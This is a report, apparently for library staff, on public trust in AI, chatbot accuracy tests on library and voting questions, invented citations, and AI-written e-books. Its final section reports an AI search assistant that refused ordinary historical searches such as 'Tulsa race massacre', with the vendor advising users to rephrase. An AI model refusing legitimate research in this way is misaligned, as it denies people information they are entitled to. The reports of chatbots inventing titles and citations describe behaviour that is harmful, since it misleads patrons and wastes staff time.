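Americans generally say they trust librarians, though library associations paid for some of the polls. The Texas Library Association's *Public Library Public Opinion Poll Results* reports a KRC Research survey in which 89% of Texans trusted librarians to choose materials that reflect their community's needs. *Public Opinion Is Clear*, from EveryLibrary, a group that campaigns for libraries, reports a 2025 poll for the Michigan Library Association in which 75% trusted librarians' decisions about collections and 79% approved of libraries' work, up from 71% in 2023. Pollsters in both states asked about librarians' judgment in choosing books, at a time of fierce argument over removing them.

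A more relevant figure comes from the Pew Charitable Trusts' *The New American Library* (2020), which reports that 78% of adults felt libraries helped them find trustworthy and reliable information. Respondents answered before ChatGPT was released, so they weren't thinking about chatbots.

In January 2026, public libraries tied with friends and family as the most trusted source of information in the American Alliance of Museums' *Tracking Trust in Museums*, with a score of 7.4 each. The respondents were museum-goers, according to Hyperallergic's *Trust in US Museums Grows Across Party Lines, Survey Finds*, and they probably like libraries more than the average person does.

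British polls show how much wording can change the result. The UK culture ministry's *Do people trust librarians* (DCMS, 2018) reported a YouGov poll of 2,000 adults on which professions were most likely to provide trustworthy information. Librarians got 46%, just behind teachers at 49%. But in Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 82% of adults trusted teachers to tell the truth. The different questions probably explain much of the gap, because it is easier to say that teachers tell the truth than to pick them out as an especially good source of information. Ipsos also interviewed by phone, while YouGov worked online. Librarians weren't on the Ipsos list, but they would probably have scored far above 46% if they had been.

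### How far the public trusts AI and the companies behind it

Americans trust AI companies much less. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for a June report on how Americans use and view AI. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% used chatbots, but 59% did not trust companies on AI and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% of people said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, as Price (2026) reported on a library news site. The rise in self-reported knowledge matters for libraries planning classes, because people who think they already understand AI may not attend.

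Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, which is trust minus distrust. AI companies scored −14, slightly better than large technology companies at −18 and news organizations at −22. People's net trust in themselves was +16, and in family members +7. Among rural Americans, 48% didn't trust AI at all, roughly double the urban rate. Small-town library directors are among the most cautious in OCLC's survey, and the people they serve may share that caution.

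Trust in chatbots as a source of information is even lower. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), from a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults about 15 sources of information on government. Only 7% trusted AI chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all. Public TV and radio, the most trusted source, reached only 27%.

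AP-NORC didn't include libraries among its 15 sources. Its 7% for chatbots isn't comparable with Pew's older figure of 78% for libraries, because AP-NORC asked about information on government and Pew asked about help in finding reliable information. If AP-NORC had included libraries, they might well have scored higher than every other source but still below 50%.

People may distrust chatbots and still find them useful. In the same poll, 46% thought AI would make it easier to understand complicated information or problems, and 22% thought it would make it harder. But 22% expected AI to make it easier to know what is true about the government, and 34% expected it to make this harder. Librarians are well placed to help with the second problem, because 71% said it was very or extremely important that factual information comes with an explanation of how it was gathered.

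### Whether people trust libraries on AI

Pollsters ask about librarians and books, or about companies and AI, but there seems to be no good recent poll on whether people trust a library's advice on AI. There also seems to be none on where people would most like to learn about AI, whether at a library, at work, from a friend or from a chatbot.

*Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (Li, Mandaloju and Chen, 2025) is the largest study of opinion on libraries and AI together. The researchers collected 112,046 English-language posts on X from November 2022 to November 2024 and used an AI model to label their tone. The model labeled 45% negative, 36% neutral and 19% positive, and the researchers concluded that the discussion was predominantly negative.

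That conclusion depends on one month, September 2024, which supplied 46,087 of the posts, 35,078 of them negative. In the other months, 24% of posts were negative and 30% were positive. Reposts made up 73% of the whole collection, and common words that September included "copyrighted," "plagiarize" and "politicians," so a few widely shared messages about copyright may explain most of the surge. The researchers also couldn't tell which posts came from librarians. The study measured what spread on X, which is little evidence of what patrons think of AI at their own library.

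General trust in libraries probably carries over to AI to some extent. Libraries don't profit when a patron subscribes to a chatbot, and people who already ask a librarian about tax forms have little reason to avoid asking about AI. But people trust librarians largely for work they have long done, and many librarians are new to AI. A quarter of the small public library directors who answered OCLC's survey don't use AI at all. A director can understand AI's risks without using it, but a patron who asks why a chatbot got something wrong needs an answer from someone who has learned how these systems fail. Patrons are less likely to check bad advice about a chatbot if it comes from a librarian they trust than if it comes from the chatbot's maker.

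## Tests of chatbots on library reference questions

Librarians need to know how often chatbots make mistakes, and on what kinds of question, to explain those mistakes to patrons. Researchers started testing chatbots on library questions soon after ChatGPT's release, but most used questions from university libraries and models that companies have since replaced. The best tests from 2026 are about voting, a common subject at public library desks. No one seems to have published a test of late-2026 models on questions from public library patrons.

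### How a test works

Researchers usually take real patron questions from a library's chat or email archive and remove anything that identifies the patrons. They ask the chatbot each question in a new conversation so that earlier questions can't affect the answer. Two or more people then score the answers, preferably without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

A patron might ask a chatbot, "When is the last day to register to vote, and what do I need to bring?" Scorers could judge the answer in four ways.

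Accuracy means that the stated facts are right. An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so a wrong deadline counts the same as a wrong room number at the election office. A question about the deadline also has no right answer until the patron names a state.

Scorers can also check whether the sources exist and are relevant, since a link may lead to a real page that covers the previous election or doesn't support the answer. *AI and Elections* (States United, 2026) cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's AI summaries often linked to sources that didn't support them, with error rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model.

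A complete answer contains everything the patron needs, such as which documents prove an address. Graders have to decide which details are essential, and a long answer can score well for completeness even if the patron overlooks one of those details, such as a deadline.

Referral means sending the patron to a person or office that can settle the question. A simple count of referrals is flawed because a chatbot could end every answer with "ask a librarian" and get a perfect score without helping anyone.

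None of these measures makes up for the missing reference interview. The patron may have moved from another county last week, or may be asking for a parent who can't leave the house. A librarian would probably find this out, but a chatbot tested on a single typed question has no chance to. This is unfair to chatbots that would have asked a follow-up question, but it can also make chatbots look better than they are if the researcher has already clarified a muddled question, which is part of a librarian's job.

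### Early tests at university libraries

Whitfield and Yang, librarians at Rider University in New Jersey, tested four chatbots on 28 questions that patrons had asked through the library's chat service between July 2023 and May 2024. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, relevance, friendliness and instructiveness. Gemini got 53% of the available points, ChatGPT 4.0 48%, ChatGPT 3.5 45% and Copilot 39%, according to Shen's (2026) review of their work, *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions*.

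Half of those points were for friendliness and instructiveness, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one if it was friendlier or more instructive. The chatbots' accuracy scores did not differ significantly, so the ranking is a poor guide to which chatbot is most accurate. Shen also points out that the scorers had reference duties at the same library, which could have biased them, and that they gave no dates for the test. With only 28 questions, a chatbot that answered 80% correctly would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

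*How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* rated an early version of ChatGPT fair overall but poor on accuracy. Its scores varied widely by type of question, with the highest on facilities and equipment and the lowest on problems with access to electronic resources. It was also weak on advanced research and on finding a particular item in a particular library.

These results are out of date, mainly because chatbots can now search the web. A chatbot with web search can read a library's opening hours and look for evidence that a book exists, whereas early ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned in training. Web search helps less when a patron can't log in to a database, since the cause may be an expired card or a setting on the vendor's server. Nobody seems to have repeated the Rider test with newer models, so it isn't known how much chatbots have improved on library questions.

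### A comparison with medical librarians

Few researchers compare chatbots' answers with librarians' answers. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did so between January and April 2025, using 45 questions about the treatment, causes and likely course of diseases. For each question, the librarians searched the medical literature and wrote a summary of the evidence. Such summaries had previously taken them about eight hours on average. Five chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3) then answered the same questions, and pairs of librarians compared the main points of each answer with those of the librarian's summary.

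In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) report that 20.9% of the 225 chatbot answers fully matched the librarians' answers, 78.7% partly matched, and one did not match at all. The five chatbots did not differ significantly.

The 20.9% figure understates the chatbots' performance, because one extra point in either answer turned a full match into a partial one. In 198 of the 225 answers, or 88%, the chatbot and the librarian agreed on every point that both covered. Omission was the more common problem. In at least 132 answers, or 59%, the chatbot left out something the librarian had included. In at least 70, the chatbot added something the librarian had not included.

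Nobody has checked whether the additional points were correct or useful. The scorers knew which answers came from chatbots, and one scorer in each pair had written the librarian's summary. Clinicians did not review the summaries, so Blasingame and colleagues describe their results as agreement, not accuracy.

The questions in the Vanderbilt test also made the task easier than work at a public library desk, because they needed no reference interview. Chatbots wrote them in a standard format that names the type of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. A patron is more likely to ask whether a mother's new pills are safe. The librarian then has to find out which pills, what else the mother takes and whether the patron has already talked to a pharmacist.

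### Three tests on voting questions

Voting is a good subject for a test because most questions have a correct answer in official sources, and the answers change between elections. A chatbot that relies on old information will get some answers wrong. According to States United, Americans once asked a librarian, an election office or a search engine about matters such as registration and polling places.

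States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the rate was zero for both, though the second test covered three states instead of six. Google's rate fell partly because it began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statement that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it kept writing full answers.

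Many answers were not very useful even when they had no errors. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers. It did so in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, probably because it had no address from which to work out the polling place. It also left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, ran a harder test in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 150 questions to each of six free models, in English and in Spanish, with web search turned on. They chose ten states partly because voting rules there had changed or were in dispute. An AI model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then scored the answers against official sources.

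In English, 29% of the answers had a flaw. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models did so 61% to 66% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Each model answered each question only once, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the other four is too big to be explained that way.

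The number and type of sources a model cited were not clearly related to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally accurate but cited very different sets of links. A long list of sources could therefore mislead patrons, who may reasonably take it as a sign that someone has checked the answer.

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. All six models usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The models were much better at rejecting false claims than at giving complete instructions, which a patron at a library desk is more likely to need.

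The third test ran up to the November 2026 elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI products, using the wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

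| Test | Date | AI products | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | A factual error | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United | January–February 2026 | The same | A factual error | 0% for both |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six free models | An incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
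| Gardner | October 2026 | Five chatbots and two Google search features | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |

The 2026 results are closer to each other than they appear in the table. Without the incomplete answers, the June failure rate in English falls from 29% to 12%, close to October's 13.9%. ChatGPT was among the better products in both tests, which may partly explain why States United found no errors in a test limited to ChatGPT and Google.

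De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their own apps and websites. A patron who uses a chatbot's website might therefore get different answers. The results still matter to libraries because vendors normally use developer interfaces to add chatbots to catalogues.

### Chatbots that libraries run themselves

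Some libraries have set up chatbots that answer from the library's own material. The University of Calgary's, launched in 2021, works in several languages and draws on the library's web pages, including its research guides and opening hours. Hanging Together's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library* describes the method, retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in the library's pages, then a language model writes an answer from them. This should reduce made-up answers, but the chatbot will still repeat outdated information from the website, such as old holiday hours.

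San José State University designed its chatbot, Kingbot, to answer questions about library services. By early 2023, users had begun to ask it things better suited to ChatGPT, according to ALA's *Library-Led AI* (2025). The library later reused Kingbot's questions and answers to build a generative version. The change in users' behavior is a problem for researchers, because archived questions reflect what people thought the service could answer at the time.

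There is little evidence on how well these chatbots perform. The University of South Florida had staff, faculty and students test its chatbot, LINK, as developers refined it. Boczar (2026), in *User Perspectives on LINK*, then surveyed users about its accuracy, usefulness and ease of use, and how much they trusted it. Users valued being able to use it at any hour. But their opinion of its accuracy is weak evidence, because people often don't know enough about what they are asking to tell whether the answer is right.

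Liu (2026), in *Chatbots for Reference Services in Academic Libraries*, put a set of structured questions to 31 library chatbots around the world. Some were AI systems and others followed fixed rules. An average across both kinds would be hard to interpret, because a chatbot limited to prewritten answers will never make up a book the way an AI system can.

All of these are university libraries. A public library considering a chatbot could test it on 60 questions from its own reference desk, after staff have removed personal details. If the chatbot gets all 60 right, its true error rate on similar questions is probably below 5%, because a chatbot with a 5% error rate would answer all 60 correctly only about one time in 20. Writing 60 reliable answers to score against might take a few days, which is a lot for a library with four staff, but a consortium could easily share the work.

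### Whether answers change with the patron's name

In a 2006 study by Shachaf and Horowitz, librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to online questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names than to those signed with white-sounding names. A 2021 study of academic libraries in England found that a Black African persona got the worst service, but a 2023 study of US academic and public libraries found largely equal treatment.

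Haining Wang of Indiana University has led two tests of whether chatbots treat library patrons differently depending on who they are. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails to university librarians, some signed with names typical of different ethnic groups and sexes. They found no differences by race or ethnicity, and minor stereotyping of women in one model. The models did change their tone and vocabulary for different kinds of patron, such as professors and undergraduates. The researchers considered this normal professional behavior.

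The later test is closer to the work of a public library. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) used three questions like those public library staff often get: how to print, sign and return a form, how to upload a résumé, and how to get back into an email account. They tested three small models that a library could run on its own machines (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B), and each wrote 2,500 answers in the public library setting.

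The researchers then trained software to guess the patron's sex or ethnicity from the answer alone. If a model wrote differently to different groups, the software should have guessed better than chance. With six ethnic groups, chance is 16.7%, and the best result was about 3 points higher, not a statistically significant difference. The software couldn't reliably guess the sex of public library patrons either. It guessed the sex of university patrons slightly better than chance from Llama's answers, because Llama opened with "Dear" and the patron's name in 66% of its replies to women and 48% of its replies to men.

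This is good news about wording, but it is weak evidence that every group got equally good help. The software analyzed only the 50 most frequent content words, so it would probably have missed a model giving one group worse advice in much the same vocabulary. Small differences could also have gone undetected because there were only five runs and the threshold for significance was strict.

Names are only one clue to a patron's background, and the emails were all in standard written English. Wang and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and others in which language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly, even while describing African Americans positively. A fairness test for a public library should therefore include questions in dialect, in broken English and in other languages.

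Chatbots did worse on voting questions in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish, with every model doing worse in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The name tests used only English, so they could not have detected either gap.

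### A vague question about a flood

This example is an illustration, not a test result. A patron in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, wants "something on the flood."

If the patron types this into a chatbot, it will probably describe the flood of 1889, which killed more than 2,200 people, and list some books about it. But Johnstown also had serious floods in 1936 and 1977, and this patron wants to know what happened to a grandfather's shoe shop in 1936. Scorers might still give the answer high marks for accuracy, sources and completeness, because every sentence could be correct and every book real. The chatbot might ask which flood the patron means, or the patron might correct it. If neither happens, a patron who doesn't know there were several floods could leave with a book about the wrong one.

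A librarian would first ask what the patron hopes to find. After learning about the shop, the librarian leaves out the family's name and asks a chatbot which sources record damage to Johnstown businesses in 1936. The chatbot lists five books, the local newspaper and old city directories. It also gives the depth of the water on the shop's street as 14 feet.

The librarian then checks the answer:

- Three of the books are in the library's catalogue. A fourth is not, but it appears in OCLC's shared catalogue, so the patron can borrow it from another library.
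- The fifth book is in neither catalogue, and its supposed author seems to have written only about railroads. The librarian leaves it off the list.
- The indexes of the three books on the shelf show that only one covers 1936. The other two are real but irrelevant.
- The newspaper for March 1936, on microfilm, gives a lower figure for the water on that street.
- The city directory for 1935 lists the shop and the one for 1937 doesn't. This is good evidence that the shop closed or moved, but not that the flood was the reason.

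The chatbot helped by suggesting the directories, though an experienced local history librarian would have thought of them anyway. The librarian spent most of the time checking, so a library that counted only the minutes taken to produce the list would greatly overstate how much time the chatbot saved.

### How invented titles add up in a list

Patrons often want a list of books, and a longer list is more likely to include an invented title. Suppose, for illustration, that each title independently has a 5% chance of being invented. The chance that all ten titles on a list are real is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the list has about a 40% chance of containing at least one book that doesn't exist.

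| Chance that each title is invented | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that one invented title doesn't make another more likely. Invented titles may cluster, because a chatbot is more likely to invent books on an obscure subject than on a popular one. If one list in ten were half invented and the other nine were real, an average of 5% of titles would still be invented, but only 10% of lists would contain an invented title.

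A spot check is not enough in either case. If one of ten titles is invented, a librarian who looks up three at random has only a 30% chance of finding it. Looking up all ten in a catalogue takes a few minutes and can save a patron from asking other libraries for a book that doesn't exist.

Chatbots with web search should invent fewer titles, but a longer list is still more likely to contain a mistake of some kind. A list of ten real books may include one unrelated to the subject, and a catalogue search by title won't always reveal that.

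### Chatbots and people at the desk

The best argument for a chatbot is that it works when the library is closed, but tests are needed to find out whether its answers are good enough. Whitfield and Yang thought that libraries could train chatbots to handle basic and local questions after hours. This seems sensible if the library supplies the answers and keeps them up to date. Questions about voting or medicine are riskier after hours, because no librarian is there to notice if the chatbot leaves something out.

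Supporters also point out that a chatbot can answer in dozens of languages. In June's voting test, every model gave Spanish speakers worse answers than English speakers, but the choice of model mattered more than the language. GPT-5.5 answered 82% of the Spanish questions accurately and completely, a higher rate than four of the other models achieved in English. At a library with no Spanish-speaking staff, a patron's alternative may be to talk with a librarian with whom they share very little language, and no test has compared a chatbot with that.

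A chatbot can summarize medical evidence much faster than a librarian who needs eight hours. But the Vanderbilt librarians' summaries often contained points that the chatbots missed, and a patron who wants to rely on a chatbot's summary still needs someone to check it. None of these tests measured the total time including the checks, so it is easy to exaggerate how much time a chatbot saves.

The main argument for human service is that a librarian finds out what the patron needs. There are good reasons to believe this, but single-question tests cannot confirm it because they leave out the reference interview for both the librarian and the chatbot. Chatbots can also hold a conversation. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a British experiment in which people who used chatbots to look into political issues learned about as much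 as people who used a search engine. That result makes it less likely that chatbots usually mislead their users, but the experiment did not compare chatbots with librarians.

Some studies found that librarians gave worse answers to people with certain names, while Wang's tests found almost no such effect in chatbots' wording. The two kinds of study measured different things, so they don't show that chatbots are fairer. But they do weaken fairness as an argument for human service, because a library shouldn't assume that its own staff are a fair standard for judging chatbots.

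A library could test the central claim by assigning consenting patrons to a chatbot, a librarian, or a librarian who uses a chatbot. A week later, it could ask the patrons whether they got what they needed. Another librarian could check the answers without knowing where they came from. If librarians with chatbots did no better than librarians without them, the library would have little reason to pay for chatbots at the desk.

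Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence supports using a chatbot for routine questions when no librarian is on duty, if it tells patrons how to reach one. The evidence doesn't support sending patrons to a chatbot while a librarian is free to help. For voting questions, staff should give patrons the official state or county website whether or not they have used a chatbot, because the election office posts rule changes there first.

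## Reported failures in library services and collections

The main evidence of what happens when chatbot mistakes reach a library is reports by librarians and journalists, since tests only count the mistakes. These reports describe patrons asking for books that don't exist, bad AI-written e-books in lending collections, search tools that rejected searches, and a school district that used ChatGPT to choose books for removal. They often show why a failure happened, but not how common such failures are.

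### A summer reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a special section called "Heat Index," which recommended 15 books for the summer. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that only five of them exist. The other ten included *Tidewater Dreams*, which was listed first and attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Rainmakers*, attributed to the Pulitzer Prize winner Percival Everett.

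Several people could have caught the error. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, used AI for research and admitted that he hadn't checked its output, according to Fortune (2025). King Features, a Hearst company that sells material to newspapers, supplied the section. It said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, in a statement included in FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. Nobody at the Sun-Times's owner reviewed the section, because the company had not usually reviewed the inserts it bought, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. King Features fired Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times promised to explain how the section came to be published.

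Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that patrons asked for the invented titles over the summer. Kristan had been getting requests for nonexistent books since late 2022, but the list made the problem worse. These patrons had seen the titles in a newspaper and may never have used a chatbot, so they would have sincerely answered no if a librarian had asked whether a title came from ChatGPT.

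### Invented citations in archives and libraries

The Library of Virginia, the state library and archive, had its first puzzling case in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release, when a researcher asked for a journal article from the 1970s. The citation looked sound because the journal, issue and date were real and the author was a noted legal historian. Librarian Dave Grabarek couldn't find the article in the journal's print or digital copies, so he went through printed indexes. His colleague Rebecca Schneider tried the article database JSTOR, OCLC's shared catalogue and the endnotes of the author's books. She finally reread the web page that had cited the article, a 300-word post on a news site, and recognized ChatGPT's style. Two of the post's three sources were invented, Schneider writes on the Library of Virginia blog.

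By December 2025 the Library of Virginia estimated that 15% of its emailed reference questions were generated by ChatGPT, according to Sarah Falls, who heads its services to researchers and spoke to Scientific American (Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*). In 2026 the library reported that such questions were still increasing and often cited nonexistent items, including historical documents that AI had attributed to its collection. Michigan librarians described a similar rise in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026).

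The 15% is the share of emailed questions that staff attribute to a chatbot, and only some of those contain invented citations. A question about a real ancestor that someone tidied up with ChatGPT would also count if staff recognized the style. Because the library holds a large archive, it may receive far more such requests than a small-town library.

Requests for invented works can increase even as chatbots improve. If three times as many people use chatbots for research and the chatbots invent citations half as often, librarians will see 50% more invented citations. Librarians have also learned what to look for, and may now attribute to AI some requests that they once blamed on a patron's bad memory.

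The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, warns on its website that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. The warning, titled *Important notice*, directs researchers to the official catalogue and to published scholarship that cites the archive. It also says that a missing reference does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. Besides wasting time, an invented reference could easily lead someone looking for records of a wartime detention to suspect a cover-up.

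A current chatbot with web search can report that it found nothing, so the notice's claim that AI tools cannot indicate that no information exists is too strong. But a web search can miss material in an archive, because much of what an archive holds has never been described online.

### Why it takes longer to prove that something doesn't exist

Librarians spend longer searching for an invented item than a real one, because they can stop once they find the real one. If there are eight places to search and each takes five minutes, a real item that is equally likely to be in any of them takes an average of 4.5 searches to find, or about 23 minutes. An invented item takes all eight searches, or 40 minutes. The difference is larger in practice, because librarians start with the most likely place and find most real items almost immediately.

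Even after 40 minutes, the librarian may not be sure whether the item exists. A published book is normally listed in many catalogues, but a letter exists in one copy, perhaps in a box whose contents nobody has listed individually. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that half of all suspicious requests are for real items.

| | Published book | Unique document |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a catalogue lists it, if it exists | 98% | 60% |
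| Chance that it exists after the catalogue search fails | 2% | 29% |

After one failed search, the librarian can safely stop looking for the book, but someone has to keep looking for the document because there is still a 29% chance that it is real. Falls similarly told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

Asking where a reference came from is the quickest defense, and it belongs in any reference interview. *How to Handle AI Generated References*, advice for staff of AskAway, a chat reference service in British Columbia, suggests confirming with a search engine that an item exists before looking for it in a library system. The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to check their sources and say if any came from AI. It also planned to limit the time its staff spend on verification.

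A time limit is reasonable, but librarians who follow one will sometimes turn away a person looking for a real work. Before chatbots, most citations that led nowhere were human mistakes. Schneider once received a request for "Chicago in Black and White" and worked out that the patron wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. A librarian who assumes that every odd title is an AI invention would not make that connection.

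### How AI-written e-books reach patrons

Patrons can also borrow books that exist but that nobody at the library would have chosen. Libraries that offer Hoopla, an e-book and audiobook lending service, usually open its whole catalogue to patrons and pay afterward for what they borrow. With OverDrive, the company behind the Libby app, librarians choose the titles they offer, as American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) explains. A Hoopla patron may borrow a book that nobody at the library has looked at, and the library pays for the loan even if the book is worthless.

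In February 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that apparently AI-generated books were common on Hoopla (*AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library*). One was a diet cookbook for people with fatty liver disease, by an author who does not seem to exist and whose portrait was AI-generated. Hundreds more were one publisher's summaries of other people's books. Baldwin Public Library in Birmingham, Michigan, was among the libraries that found AI-generated books in their Hoopla catalogues, according to *Public libraries confronted with influx of AI-generated audiobooks* (Genson, 2025).

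Within days, Hoopla told librarians in two emails obtained by 404 Media that it had revised its collection policy, removed nearly all summaries and dropped some publishers and authors. It also reminded libraries that they could opt out of all titles that publishers had tagged as AI-generated. Jennie Rose Halperin, who directs the advocacy group Library Futures, replied that Hoopla had broken librarians' trust for profit and that its statement gave little detail.

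The opt-out depends on publishers' tags, so a publisher can avoid losing loans by hiding its use of AI. Hoopla has since added software that flags titles with signs such as odd phrasing, doubtful authors or strange page counts, and an employee reviews each flagged title. Hoopla says a newer tool lets librarians view and remove AI-generated or AI-narrated titles, using Hoopla's own flags as well as publishers' tags.

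Hoopla added more than 75,000 titles in January 2026 and declined nearly 20,000 as AI-generated or low-quality. In June it was receiving over 3,400 books a day and blocking about 300, and it had removed more than 220,000 titles from its catalogue, according to Hoopla's *Straight Download Episode 15 Summary* (2026).

The share that Hoopla rejected therefore fell from at least a fifth in January to about 9% in June. Distributors might have stopped sending the worst books, Hoopla might have loosened its screening, or bad books might have become harder to recognize. The two sets of figures may also count different things. Both combine AI-generated books with other bad books, and both leave out the books that reviewers missed, which are the ones patrons see.

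### Books that librarians chose themselves

Choosing each title individually helps libraries avoid AI-generated books, but it doesn't keep all of them out. Sondra Eklund, who buys children's books for a public library system in Virginia, ordered a print book about rabbits from an unfamiliar publisher after seeing only its cover. The book told children that rabbits "can even make their own clothes." Eklund suspects that AI wrote it. The publisher printed copies only to order, so the library couldn't return it.

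A case in Washington State is harder to judge. After a patron complained about a corrupted audiobook file, the librarian Robin Bradford noticed that the narrator was a synthesized voice. Bradford then found more than 100 thrillers with the same narrator in the library's OverDrive collection, all from Lukeman Literary Management. The copyright claims for many of the company's titles exclude AI-generated text. According to one copyright record, humans wrote an estimated 60% to 80% of the book, and a writer revised almost all the rest. Noah Lukeman, the company's president, told American Libraries that only a small portion of its titles used AI in this way and that readers' ratings should decide the books' worth.

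Bradford agrees that many patrons enjoy these books but doubts that they know about the AI. The rabbit book was poor quality, but the thrillers may be good entertainment. The complaint about the thrillers is that patrons couldn't make an informed choice. Labels would address that complaint without removing any books. Sarah Lamdan of ALA, quoted by Willison (2025), has argued that people who choose AI e-books should know what they are choosing.

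Librarians need to identify AI-generated books before they can label them. WebJunction (2026) published a January 2026 chat in which no one who answered knew of a filter for AI-generated books at Ingram, a large book supplier. One participant had asked Ingram for a way to exclude self-published and print-on-demand titles and learned that there was none. Such a filter would also have hidden books by many human authors, including local ones a public library might want to support.

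The most serious possible harm is from bad advice. The New York Mycological Society has warned people not to buy AI-written guides to wild mushrooms, because a mistake could kill someone. The warning doesn't describe a poisoning caused by a library book, but it gives librarians a good reason to check health, foraging and legal titles before thrillers.

Some libraries considered dropping Hoopla. In February 2025 St. Louis Public Library's *2025 Requests for Reconsideration* (2025) recorded a formal request to reconsider the service because of its AI-produced material and poor quality control. The library kept the service, citing Hoopla's promised changes, strong demand from patrons and material that it couldn't get elsewhere. That was probably the right decision, since cancelling would have removed thousands of good books along with the bad ones, although the library was relying on promises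 made only days earlier.

### How an AI search feature writes a summary

Embedded AI features fail in less visible ways. The simplest features only rewrite a search. In Explora, an EBSCO product available in Virginia's public libraries, a patron can type an ordinary sentence asking how climate change affects Virginia. The software turns it into a structured search that also looks for terms such as "global warming" and "consequence." The patron still gets a list of documents and decides what to read.

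Other features write an answer. Primo Research Assistant, made by Clarivate's subsidiary Ex Libris, is one that many university libraries use. Charles Sturt University in Australia describes how it works:

1. A language model turns the patron's question into a search query with several variations.
2. The software runs these against a large index of library records.
3. AI ranks the 30 most relevant results and picks the best five.
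4. The model writes a short overview from the abstracts of those five and adds citations.

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely, as with the University of Calgary's chatbot, but HKUST Library in Hong Kong warns that a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. Abstracts leave out most of an article's evidence and qualifications, so a summary of five abstracts can sound more certain than the research is.

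An Illinois library consortium found that the tool's index excluded news and the collections of some large providers, including JSTOR and Elsevier, and that the tool did not make this clear to users (CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*). A student could therefore read a fluent overview of a subject and not realize that it omitted the best-known work.

### Searches on genocide and lynching that returned nothing

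In March 2025 Ex Libris released a similar assistant for Summon, another library search product. Within a week, librarians reported that it gave an error message for "Tulsa race massacre," the 1921 attack by white mobs on a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Jay Singley, who works at a library for high school students in North Carolina, then tested other subjects systematically and found that searches on the Rwandan and Armenian genocides, lynching, the Gaza war, January 6 and COVID-19 also failed (Singley, in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*).

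Ex Libris blamed its AI provider's safeguards and suggested rephrasing, for example as "tulsa black wall street," which works only for someone who already knows the history.

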